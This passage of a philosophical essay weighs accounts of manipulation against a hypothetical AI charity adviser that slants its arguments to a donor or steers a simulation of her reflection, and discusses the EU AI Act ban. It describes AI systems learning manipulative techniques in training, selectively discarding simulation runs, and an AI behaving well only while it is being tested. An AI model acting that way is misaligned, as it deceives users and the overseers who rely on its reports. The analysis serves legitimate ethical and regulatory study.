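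Gorin gives two further cases against this broader definition. In the first, a candidate cares only about global warming but wins office by arguing well for popular policies, which we may assume are also the right ones. This case is not decisive, because she hid her plans for emissions from voters who would have wanted to know them. The second case is clearer. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends those months earning your trust with sound arguments and sensible advice, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything you came to believe was well supported, and you had good reason to trust them, but if you read about the plan in their diary, you would probably say they had been manipulating you.

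The philosopher Massimo Renzo gives a more careful version of the account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. He holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. This leaves open which reasons matter, such as those the person recognizes or those that exist even if the person doesn't recognize them.

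In the persuaded version, Ruth listens, weighs the arguments and decides, so the system doesn't bypass her reason, but it may well subvert it. If she cares about small chances of very large benefits, leaving out B's estimates prevents her from serving her own values. If she would have picked A anyway, only something like Renzo's version still applies, because she may have picked A for the wrong reasons.

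### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as levers in a person's mind, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what someone believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. An influencer acts manipulatively if he tries, even unsuccessfully, to move someone's levers away from the settings he considers ideal for that person.

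This definition fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* well. He insinuates that Othello's wife is unfaithful, directs Othello's attention to evidence he knows is worthless, and stirs up jealousy he knows is unfounded. The definition covers all three tactics, none of which requires an outright lie.

Noggle uses the influencer's own standards because he wants manipulation to parallel lying. People lie if they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it. On his view, the same tactic can be innocent or manipulative. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the speaker thinks their suffering deserves that much attention, and manipulation if the speaker thinks it is irrelevant.

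Sincerity therefore becomes a complete defence against the charge of manipulation, which is hard to accept. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear believes the fear is appropriate, so on this account he manipulates no one. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the similar case of a sincere advertiser, Noggle maintained that the advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not lying. He adds that the sincere racist may be doing something worse than manipulating people. That may be true, but the racist's audience ends up with the same groundless fear whether he is sincere or not.

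In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that the definition also misses manipulators who don't want to lead anyone astray. For example, a school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils will reach for it. He wants them to eat well and may not care whether they choose the food for good reasons, but he isn't trying to give them bad ones. Klenk considers this manipulation. Readers who see it as harmless will find the example a weaker objection to the definition.

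On Noggle's account, whether the system manipulates Ruth depends on what the influencer, here the company, thinks of B's estimates. If the company believes that they are relevant and has the system leave them out, it manipulates her. If it sincerely believes that speculative research deserves no weight, the same conversation is what Noggle calls counselling, and Ruth could not tell the difference even from the full transcript.

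### Pressure and weakness

Someone who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early version by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it and could refuse, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward.

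Defining manipulation as pressure explains nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail better than defining it as trickery does, but it can't explain Iago, who misleads Othello without pressing him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate someone. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite the two kinds by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, people who yield to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgment. That doesn't seem true in general, since giving in to a nagging relative can be a sensible way to get some peace.

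Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper suggests a different common element, defining manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill builds on this by defining a weakness as a trait or disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in a way that is typically not in that person's interest. On her account, manipulating people means intentionally making them succumb to such a weakness, whether they already had it or the manipulator created it by changing their situation.

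Barnhill tests this on pairs of similar cases. A father manipulates his daughter if he makes her feel guilty enough to cancel a holiday in Brazil by telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. If she has embezzled money and he makes her feel guilty enough to return it, he doesn't manipulate her, because the guilt is appropriate. Baking cookies before showing buyers round a house is manipulation, but putting fresh cookies in a bakery window isn't, because the smell is evidence about the cookies but not about the house.

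Gorin's failed liar is also a problem for Barnhill's definition. Trusting someone who has given you two months of excellent advice is hardly a weakness, and if it isn't one, the definition excludes a case that looks manipulative.

The system pressures Ruth only if it keeps raising A after she has said no. Weakness fits better if, like many people, she gives too much weight to whatever she hears first. The reference to self-interest is hard to apply because she gives away £10,000 whichever charity she picks. Barnhill's definition can still apply, since it requires only that this kind of lapse *typically* works against a person's self-interest, and being easily swayed by one-sided arguments usually does.

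A manipulator can also change someone's options rather than their state of mind. In Rudinow's example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist knows he is pretending, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that he has manipulated her too, even though she believes nothing false. The political scientist William Riker used the word *heresthetic* for tactics like this, such as gerrymandering, and described them as "structuring the world so you can win". Many definitions of manipulation exclude them. Noggle would rather call them manoeuvring, and Barnhill sets them aside because she has no account that covers both kinds of tactic.

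### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In their fuller definition, the manipulator also intentionally targets and exploits weak points in the person's decision-making. The doctor who quotes the 10% death rate fits this well, because his patient probably doesn't know that the wording affects her choice.

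Secrecy often helps a manipulator, but some cases suggest that it isn't essential. When a father makes his daughter feel guilty so that she cancels her trip to Brazil, Barnhill notes that she may know exactly what he is doing and feel guilty anyway. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator must hide their intention, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't hiding anything.

In Ruth's case, the system shows her its arguments but hides how it chose them. If she could find B's estimates with five minutes of searching, she could easily discover that the system had left them out, but not so easily why. The account therefore applies clearly only if the way the system chose its arguments is part of how it influenced her, and it is reasonable to say that it was.

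The company might reply that the system had to begin with some argument, so beginning with A's results can't be manipulation. Defenders of *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented that push people towards one option, have argued similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

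### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks manipulation is negligent influence. Manipulators pick a method because it works, and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognize those reasons. A picture or a show of emotion can do this, just as an argument can. Klenk thinks philosophers have focused too much on manipulators' intentions and should look at what manipulators fail to care about.

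Klenk states the account as two conditions and says that people manipulate if they violate either:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer chose the method, it would reveal reasons to the target.

The strongest example for the account is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. Her arguments do reveal reasons, but she would have used bad arguments if they had worked better. The account also covers the sulking partner and the cafeteria manager, and it allows for people who manipulate without realizing it because they are too intent on getting their way to think about how they do it.

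Klenk adds the second condition to deal with someone like Mr Spock, whom others can influence only through written proofs. Because proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, nobody could violate the first condition with him, but nobody could violate the second either. Taken literally, the second condition also makes a manipulator of a conscientious teacher whose explanation happens to confuse the class, since her method did not reveal reasons. The idea that manipulators don't care about revealing reasons is more convincing than the formula.

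Even that idea is broad enough to include the smile at the clerk. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and joking friends often manipulate one another, and says context determines whether this is wrong.

The persuaded version fits this account most clearly. The system picks arguments because they get donors to choose A, and it would have used them even if Ruth had learned nothing useful from them. This version fits the account even if A is the better charity and the company sincerely believes it is.

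### Doing without a definition

Every account so far handles some case badly, and Cohen suspects that no definition will succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his book treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples more or less closely. The cluster is held together by a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a machine. The metaphor fits better if the influencer intends to operate the target like this, gets into the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, conceals the method, produces effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. No particular combination of these features is both necessary and sufficient.

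Ruth's conversation with the system has several of these features. The most pronounced is the departure from what she had reason to expect, because she had asked the system to send the money where she would want it to go after careful reflection. One-sided arguments are less excusable from a system that has accepted this task than from a street fundraiser, whom everyone expects to favour one charity.

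Cohen's approach explains why the counterexamples are so easy to produce, since a case can lack any one feature and still resemble manipulation in other ways. It is less helpful with an unfamiliar case, where people may disagree about how much resemblance is enough. Cohen also denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since much of it eases awkwardness and helps people get along. If he is right, showing that the system manipulated Ruth would not be enough to show that it wronged her.

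### Why manipulation is wrong

Harm can't be the only reason to object to manipulation. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner in her mind but is tempted to stay, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may be justified, but that it would have been better to help her without manipulation. His act is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. Harm to Ruth also explains little of what is wrong in her case. She parts with £10,000 either way, and if A is the worse choice, most of the loss falls on the people B would have helped.

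Many philosophers say that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment. Sarah Buss doubts that this explains much. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets and count on them to make it. She also denies that an autonomous person would always refuse to be manipulated. People value courtship, for example, though it often involves a good deal of manipulation.

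Buss's critics can reply that autonomy involves more than making a choice. People who rely on false or badly selected information may choose freely and still be less able to achieve their aims. The critics can also say that the manipulation people welcome in romance is not the wrongful kind. The first reply is persuasive in Ruth's case. Buss is right that Ruth picks A herself, but Ruth wanted to give where careful reflection would lead her, and the slanted arguments made that less likely.

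A third explanation is that manipulation is disrespectful. Noggle argues that rational agents aim to have true beliefs, reason from relevant ones and act on the result, and that manipulators treat their targets as less than persons by trying to defeat these aims. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Renzo adds that manipulators use the target's ability to act on reasons for their own ends, rather than disabling it. He thinks this is true even of well-meaning manipulators, who impose the end of making someone succeed instead of leaving her free to pursue her goals in her own way.

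Respect seems to best explain the version in which the system persuades Ruth. The system needs Ruth to think about the charities only because that is the quickest way to get the money to A. This explanation doesn't depend on whether A is a good charity or on whether Ruth ever regrets her choice.

Sophie Gibert is more sceptical. She argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right of the target's. On her view, whether the company's conduct counts as manipulation would matter less than which of Ruth's rights it infringed, if any.

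### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

As with steering, a system trained to increase gifts to A could learn to slant its arguments without anyone at the company intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses cases like this and describes four dimensions that a definition could use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to change what someone believes if doing so raises its reward in training. We can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and seeing whether a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person's beliefs. In Ruth's case, the path runs from the system's messages to her opinion of A, then to her gift and the reward. A system with this incentive doesn't necessarily act on it, and an untrained system could very occasionally behave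 manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

*Intent* is meant to separate such accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One way to look for intent is to change what works and see whether the system adapts. If donors stopped responding to documented results and the system switched to stories about individual patients, its behaviour would look like a plan to influence them rather than a fixed habit. However, there is no agreed test or threshold for intent.

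*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that when people know about the influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Neither category fits the daughter whose father makes her feel guilty about Brazil. She sees what he is doing and resents it, but she could still go.

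*Harm* depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For Ruth, the alternative could be a fair conversation with the same system, a conversation with a different charity adviser, or no conversation at all. Choosing among these involves judging what she was entitled to, so we can't determine by measurement alone whether the system harmed her.

People can apparently manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't realize it. One could still insist that manipulation requires a humanlike intention, in which case the system can't manipulate Ruth however it behaves. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like".

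The carelessness account gives a more practical answer because it can apply to the people who built the system. If the company rewards the system for gifts to A and takes no care over how it obtains them, the company has been careless about Ruth's reasons, whether or not the system intends anything. Carroll and colleagues also hold that designers remain responsible even if we speak of their system as having intent.

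### What each account requires

The accounts disagree most about what makes an influence faulty. They also disagree about whom it has to reach and what it has to affect, which will matter when the system only simulates Ruth.

| Account | Whom the influence must reach | What it must affect | What makes it faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Someone capable of reasoning | Behaviour, by a route that doesn't involve reasoning | It gives the person's reasoning no part to play |
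| Subverting reason | Someone deciding what to believe or do | How well that person reasons | It hinders the person in pursuing her own ends, or in doing what she really has reason to do |
| Trickery | Someone with beliefs, desires or emotions, though an attempt is enough | Any of those states | It departs from what the influencer thinks ideal for that person |
| Pressure | Someone who could refuse | Willingness to refuse | It attaches a cost to refusing, short of coercion, instead of convincing the person |
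| Changing the situation | Someone with a choice to make | The options | Philosophers have no agreed standard |
| Exploiting weakness | Someone with a real or supposed weakness | The person's response, through that weakness | In Barnhill's version, it departs from the manipulator's ideals in a way that is typically against the person's interest |
| Hidden influence | Someone who makes decisions | Those decisions | The person is unaware of how it works and couldn't easily find out |
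| Carelessness | Someone who can respond to reasons | Behaviour, thoughts or feelings | The influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons |
| Cluster concept | Someone with a mind to get into | The person's psychology, as if it were a machine | It resembles clear cases of manipulation, to a greater or lesser degree |

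## Whether anyone is manipulated when nobody is addressed

In the persuaded version of Ruth's case, the system has someone to influence, because Ruth listens to its arguments and then decides. In the steered version, the operator works only on a simulation. It sends the money without telling Ruth anything, and her own thinking goes on as before. This suggests a short argument that the operator hasn't manipulated her:

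1. *The target premise.* Manipulating someone means influencing that person's mind or conduct, or at least trying to.
2. *The no-influence premise.* When the operator reruns the simulation and keeps a run that ends in charity A, it doesn't influence Ruth's mind or conduct, and it doesn't try to.
3. *The conclusion.* The operator therefore doesn't manipulate Ruth.

The no-influence premise depends on two assumptions: that the company meant to be honest when Ruth signed up and decided to steer only later, and that it makes a single payment and never reports it to her. Without these assumptions, the company might also be influencing her decision to use the system.

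The operator changed what Ruth gave without changing anything she thought or decided. Someone could still object that this changed her conduct, because she authorized the system to give on her behalf and its gift therefore counts as hers, much as a contract signed by an agent can bind the person the agent works for. But a forger who wrote a cheque to charity A from Ruth's account would also change where her money went, and few people would say that he had manipulated her.

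### What the accounts imply

Most accounts of manipulation directly support the target premise, because trickery, pressure, hidden influence and exploiting a weakness all require a person as their target. Renzo's account also supports it, because on that account manipulators use the target's own reasoning. In the steered version, the company does not need Ruth's reasoning.

Steering can fall just short of a definition of manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists four conditions in an early definition that the political theorist Alan Ware proposed in 1981. The manipulator changes what someone values or chooses, or her reasons for choosing it. He does this by restricting her alternatives or by structuring how she chooses among them. She doesn't know or doesn't understand how he affects her choices. Finally, a person in his position would normally be morally responsible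 for the results. The company is responsible for the results, and Ruth knows nothing about the discarded runs. But she doesn't choose anything differently, so Ware's definition excludes the case.

An influence that bypasses someone's reason has to produce behaviour in that person, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The steering produces no behaviour in Ruth, so it doesn't bypass her reason, even though her reasoning plays no part in it. Her reasoning plays no part in the honest version either, so if leaving it out were enough for manipulation, the honest operator would be manipulating her too.

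The carelessness account has the same difficulty. The company doesn't care whether its method reveals reasons to Ruth, and the method reveals none. Under Klenk's conditions, read literally, this would be manipulation. But the honest operator doesn't reveal reasons to Ruth either, and neither does the bank that transfers the money. The account is plausible only for methods of influencing people, so it presupposes the target premise.

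Two other definitions seem to offer a way around the argument. The political theorist Robert Goodin defines manipulation as power that someone exercises deceptively and against another person's *putative will*, meaning what that person would have decided without the interference. Suppose the honest procedure would have picked charity B. The company has then used its power over Ruth's money secretly and, it seems, against her will, and neither of Goodin's conditions explicitly requires an effect on her mind. But he also describes manipulation as bending someone's will so that she turns away from what she was going to do. Ruth had left the choice to the system, so without the steering she would have made no decision. At most, B is what she would have chosen if she had reflected, which she never did.

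The philosopher Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One could say that Ruth now makes her charity decisions by having a machine simulate her, and that the company has perverted this process. That would be the best reason to reject the no-influence premise, and it is more persuasive if Ruth consults the system often and treats its answers as her own conclusions, as people do with a notebook they rely on to remember things. In the steered version, though, she never looks at the answer. She is more like someone who has authorized a solicitor to sell her house. If the solicitor sells it cheaply to a friend, he abuses the authority she gave him without changing how she thinks.

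Only Cohen's cluster account clearly rejects the target premise as a strict requirement, because it treats no single feature as necessary for manipulation. The steering is hidden, has an effect that Ruth doesn't want, and departs from what she had reason to expect. But the company doesn't influence her thinking or exploit her psychology, and Cohen's central metaphor, of operating a person like a machine, fits poorly because Ruth isn't what the company is operating. On this account, the steered version is some distance from the clear cases, and no sharp line determines whether it still counts as manipulation.

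### Is the simulated Ruth the target?

Nobody argues with Ruth, but the operator presents arguments to a model of her, and the order of the arguments affects the model's output. Perhaps the operator is manipulating the model.

If the model is only a statistical formula fitted to Ruth's past gifts, it has no reasoning to bypass. A language model is a harder case because it can reply to an argument and change its answer when given a better one. It therefore responds to reasons, at least in the sense that its output varies with them. It may also have something like a weakness, because if the actual Ruth gives too much weight to whatever she hears first, an accurate model of her will too.

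The operator exploits its knowledge of a real weakness of Ruth's when it uses that tendency. But Barnhill's account requires the manipulator to make someone succumb to a weakness, and Ruth hasn't succumbed to anything. The model has succumbed, in a sense, but it has no money to lose and, unless it is sentient, no interests of its own, so it is hard to see how changing the order of the arguments could wrong it.

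Requiring a mind in the target but not in the manipulator may seem inconsistent, since Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to an AI system, in a limited sense, without claiming that it has a mind. We can likewise say, in a limited sense, that the operator manipulates a model. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists manipulate variables and pilots manipulate a plane's controls, and that nobody disapproves. The honest operator also manipulates its model in this sense, so manipulation of this kind is no reason to object to the steered version in particular.

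People often simulate each other. Suppose Ruth's nephew imagines telling her a false story about his debts, and imagines her giving him £500. He manipulates her if he then tells her the story, but not if he only imagines it. If he uses his access to her bank account to pay himself £500 because the imagined Ruth agreed, he has done something wrong, but he still hasn't manipulated her. The steered version is most like this last case, but with a much more detailed simulation.

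### If the simulation is a person

A sufficiently detailed simulation might be sentient, and then someone would actually experience the deliberation. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky responds that he can imagine people and roughly predict them without creating new people, and that an extrapolation doesn't have to be perfect. He accepts that a rule against sentient simulations may limit how accurately a system can predict an individual. But he suggests that humanity as a whole might still be predictable enough, because statistical predictions about a population can be much more reliable than predictions about one person. For example, the system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition.

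This doesn't help Ruth's operator, which needs an answer for one person. It may have to choose between a crude model that is unlikely to be sentient and a more accurate one that might be. Yudkowsky also worries that avoiding sentience could systematically bias the results, or block the extrapolation of people's views on particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient. For example, if simulating deep sympathy required creating someone who felt it, a non-sentient model of Ruth might undervalue the charities she would support out of sympathy.

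The digital twins researchers have tested so far are poor copies of the people they model. That doesn't settle whether they are sentient, because a poor copy of Ruth could still have experiences of its own.

Suppose the simulated Ruth is a person, and the operator uses a certain order of arguments because it predicts that order will lead her to charity A. The operator then does to her roughly what the system does to the actual Ruth in the persuaded version, and the same accounts would count it as manipulation.

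The case is less clear if the operator finds A by rerunning the simulation. In each run, the simulated Ruth may get the same accurate arguments in a reasonable order, from an operator that can't foresee what she will conclude. The operator steers the result by discarding the unwanted runs, after each simulated Ruth has made up her mind. The carelessness account could still apply, since the operator tries each order in the hope of getting A and doesn't care whether it helps her see her reasons. On the trickery account, there may be no manipulation in any of the runs. In any case, a simulated Ruth would have a more serious complaint about the company creating her to settle a donation and then switching her off.

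Wronging the idealized Ruth would not by itself wrong the actual Ruth. Suppose the company asks Ruth's twin sister what Ruth would want, and gives her slanted arguments until she says "A". The sister can complain that the company manipulated her, while Ruth has a different complaint, about how the company used her sister's answer.

Even if the simulation is perfect, the actual Ruth has not heard the arguments, remembers nothing of the deliberation and believes what she believed before. One might object that a perfect simulation, unlike a sister, has Ruth's own memories and values and so *is* Ruth. But even if both have an equal claim to be the woman who signed up for the service, they now think separately, and the operator has influenced only the simulation.

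### The people who rely on the answer

Steering may also influence actual people other than Ruth. Suppose a trustee has to approve every payment from her charitable fund. The company truthfully tells the trustee that a simulation of Ruth's reflection ended with her choosing charity A, but leaves out the runs that ended differently. The trustee concludes that Ruth would want A and approves the payment.

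The company has plausibly manipulated the trustee. It led the trustee to trust a result that the company knew was weak evidence, and the trustee couldn't easily have found out about the other runs. But this makes the trustee the target of the manipulation, while Ruth is only affected by it. Similarly, in *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by working on his jealousy, and Othello's wife, Desdemona, is killed as a result.

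Whether anyone is in the trustee's position depends on how the company is organized. If a manager steers the result and an employee approves the payment without knowing this, the manager has misled the employee. If the AI system picks the settings itself and reports the result as an honest idealization, it may mislead the whole company. But if software makes the payment automatically and everyone involved knows about the discarded runs, nobody is manipulated.

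Ruth may also rely on the system if we drop the assumptions that kept her out of it. If the company already intends to steer when she signs up, it gets her to hand over the decision with a promise it doesn't plan to keep. If it starts steering later, and she renews each year because she still believes the promise, its silence helps keep her as a customer. If it sends her a statement that her considered judgement favours A, she may come to believe this and leave A money in her will.

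In these cases the company does influence Ruth, through its promise, its silence or its statement, and the steering makes each of these misleading. Several of the accounts would count this as manipulation. A real company would find it hard to avoid all three for long. The no-target argument may therefore be sound, yet few actual companies could use it to show that they don't manipulate their customers.

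### Changing Ruth's situation

A manipulator can change someone's options without influencing her thinking, as the man in Rudinow's hospital example did to the psychiatrist who had to admit him. Perhaps the company has done something similar to Ruth, who could have given her £10,000 to charity B before the payment but not afterwards.

Noggle divides such tactics into two kinds. Some change a situation so that people decide differently. For example, legislators who oppose a bill may attach an amendment so unattractive that the bill's supporters vote it down. Similarly, the psychiatrist does what the man wants once he has left her no good alternative. Other tactics change the outcome without changing anyone's decision. When a party redraws electoral districts to pack its opponents' voters into a few of them, everyone can vote as before and the party still wins more seats.

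Unlike the legislators and the psychiatrist, Ruth never makes a choice in the altered situation. That would change if the company used the steered result to draw up a shortlist and asked her to choose between A and a charity known for wasting money. She would then pick A for a good reason, and the company would have manipulated her by controlling her options.

A person can lose an option without being manipulated. Noggle compares changing someone's situation to setting a trap, which closes options, and psychological manipulation to a trick, which gets the target to choose one option while leaving the others available. But a trap usually works because somebody walks into it. The steered payment takes away Ruth's option of giving the money to B without any further step by her, as a theft would. Even in the honest version, she can no longer give the money to A once the system has sent it to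 B.

The line between a trick and a trap isn't always clear. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way changes his friend's options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he also interferes with her psychology at least as directly as Iago does by dropping a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. These cases don't undermine the no-target argument, because both the friend and Othello end up thinking or acting differently. Redrawing electoral districts is a better comparison for steering, since it works even if nobody thinks or acts differently.

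### Rigging a vote

People say a party has manipulated an election even when it hasn't influenced any voters. They may mean it rigged the procedure that turns votes into a result. The order in which a committee takes its votes can also change the result.

Suppose three committee members, Dev, Ella and Finn, have to choose one of three charities.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
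|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | A | B | C |
| Ella | B | C | A |
| Finn | C | A | B |

If the committee votes between A and B, A wins two to one because Dev and Finn prefer it. B beats C with the votes of Dev and Ella, and C beats A with the votes of Ella and Finn. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is consistent.

The chair decides that the committee will first vote between two charities and then put the winner against the third. A chair who wants A starts with B against C. B wins and then loses to A. A chair who wants B starts with A against C. C wins and then loses to B. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. As long as everyone votes for the charity they prefer in each round, the charity the chair saves for last wins.

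The members can thwart the chair's plan if they see what the chair is doing. When the chair starts with B against C, Ella can foresee that B would then lose to A, her last choice. If she votes for C instead, C wins the first round and then beats A, so she gets her second choice. But a chair who expects this can start with A against C and leave B for the second round. Everyone can see that A would beat B in that round, but that C would lose to B. Finn likes C best, but he prefers A to B, so he joins Dev in voting for A, and A wins both rounds. The chair's advantage comes from knowing how the members will vote.

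The same thing can happen inside one person's deliberation. Suppose Ruth cares about three things: documented results, the size of the possible benefit and the urgency of the need. Ranking the charities by each of these gives the same three rankings as Dev's, Ella's and Finn's. The simulated Ruth compares two charities at a time and keeps the one that does better on at least two of the three criteria. The operator can make A win by introducing it last. Every comparison accurately reflects what Ruth cares about, and the operator hasn't slanted any argument. Ruth lacks even the limited protection that Ella had, because there are no separate voters here who could vote tactically.

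In this sense of the word, the operator of the steered system manipulates the idealization, as the chair manipulates the agenda. This doesn't contradict the no-target argument, which is about whether the operator manipulates Ruth.

### Is rigging as bad as manipulating a person?

Riker called such tactics *heresthetic* and saw nothing wrong in them as such. In one of his cases, the chairperson of an aviation club arranged a series of votes about which planes to lease so that his own favourites would win. Noggle reports that Riker defended him on the grounds that the club had no settled collective preference, because different voting procedures would have produced different results. On this view, the chairperson didn't override the will of the group, and he "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda". Riker thought it "an odd standard to require a man to act against himself".

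Ruth's operator could use much the same defence. If reflecting in one order would lead her to A and reflecting in another would lead her to B, neither is uniquely what she would want, so the operator hasn't taken anything from her by picking A.

Noggle finds Riker's reasoning less convincing when Riker extends it to electoral districts. Even if no way to draw a district is uniquely correct, a map that disenfranchises a group isn't necessarily as legitimate as one that represents the group roughly in proportion to its numbers. The defence is weaker still in Ruth's case because her operator does have neutral options. It could choose the order at random, divide the money or tell her that the simulation gave no clear answer. Also, the chairperson was presumably a member of the club, with a preference of his own that deserved to count. The company has no such stake in Ruth's decision about her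 own money, so it should leave its own preference out, without having to act against it.

Noggle suggests that rigging may be wrong because it is a kind of power grab. Setting an agenda or drawing a boundary is supposed to be an administrative task, but the rigger uses it to exercise power that the rules were never meant to give him. The steered version fits this description well, because Ruth left the order of the arguments to the operator as a technical matter, and the operator used that order to decide where her money went.

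Noggle also raises the possibility that, because politicians usually hide this kind of tactic, we may be confusing the wrong of hiding it with a wrong in the tactic itself. We can test this by imagining that the tactic is used openly. A party that announces it is redrawing the map to keep itself in power still treats voters unfairly, because most of them can't easily move to another district. If the company told Ruth in advance that it would rerun her simulation until it produced A, she could cancel. If she stayed, she would in effect be choosing to give to A. Secrecy is therefore a bigger part of what is wrong with steering than of what is wrong with rigging an election.

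But Ruth has to be able to understand what is disclosed. The political theorist Andrew Sabl describes how politicians can release so much procedural detail that outsiders can't see how the politicians are exploiting it, and learning enough to find out is often not worth an outsider's time, he adds. Even if the company published every order of arguments and every stopping rule it tried, Ruth would probably understand no more than she did before.

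Rigging a situation can be as bad as manipulating a person, or worse, but the objection to it is different. The usual objection to manipulation is that the manipulator uses another person's mind as a tool to get his way. According to Noggle, changing a situation leaves people free to form their own will but limits their ability to carry it out. The steered version is therefore manipulation in the rigging sense, but the standard arguments about deceived or pressured minds don't apply to it. The wrong must lie in what the company did with Ruth's authority and money.

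### What the EU's ban covers

Legislators have had to decide which of these meanings to use. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by AI in Article 5(1)(a), and the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
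2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

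For the ban to apply, there must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If Ruth's company operated in the EU, the ban would probably not cover the steered version. Ruth doesn't make a decision, so there is no behaviour of hers to distort, even though the company uses an AI system and may well be doing so deceptively. The wording of the Act includes something very close to the target premise. The guidelines mention manipulative techniques that exploit "situational factors", but only as a way of influencing somebody's behaviour. They also advise reading the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are high.

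The persuaded version comes closer to falling under the ban. The system influences Ruth's decision, and it doesn't matter whether anyone at the company intended this, because the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. The European Commission notes that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts a consumer's decision. But Ruth was going to give away £10,000 anyway, so it would be hard to show that choosing A over B caused anyone significant harm. The company might also appeal to *Recital 29* of the Act, under which common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

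The steered version could fall within the ban when a trustee acts on it, because the person whose behaviour the system distorts need not be the person harmed. Suppose an operator steers a system's report of what an unconscious patient would want, and a relative relies on that report to refuse treatment. The system distorts the relative's decision, and the patient suffers the harm. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which an AI system learns to recognize when people are testing it and behaves well only until the test is over. It deceives the testers, but the harm may fall on anyone exposed to the system later.

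The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

Other laws may be more useful to Ruth. The European Commission says that a practice outside the ban can still break data protection or consumer law. EU consumer law prohibits misleading practices that are likely to lead people into transactions they would otherwise avoid, and it doesn't require proof that a practice changed anyone's behaviour. If the company advertises that it sends donors' money where they would want it to go after careful reflection, and then steers the results, it may be misleading people into signing up. Ruth herself decides whether to sign up, so a regulator could act on the advertisement without proving that the steering manipulated her.

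## Whether a steered idealization still says what the person would want

When the operator sends Ruth's money to charity A because of a steered run, it implies that she would want the money to go there after careful reflection. The company could defend this by pointing out that a reasonable procedure did end in A.

Whether this defence works depends on whether there is a fact about what Ruth would want:

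- If there is, the operator's answer is either false or true only by luck, because it would have reported A whatever the fact was.
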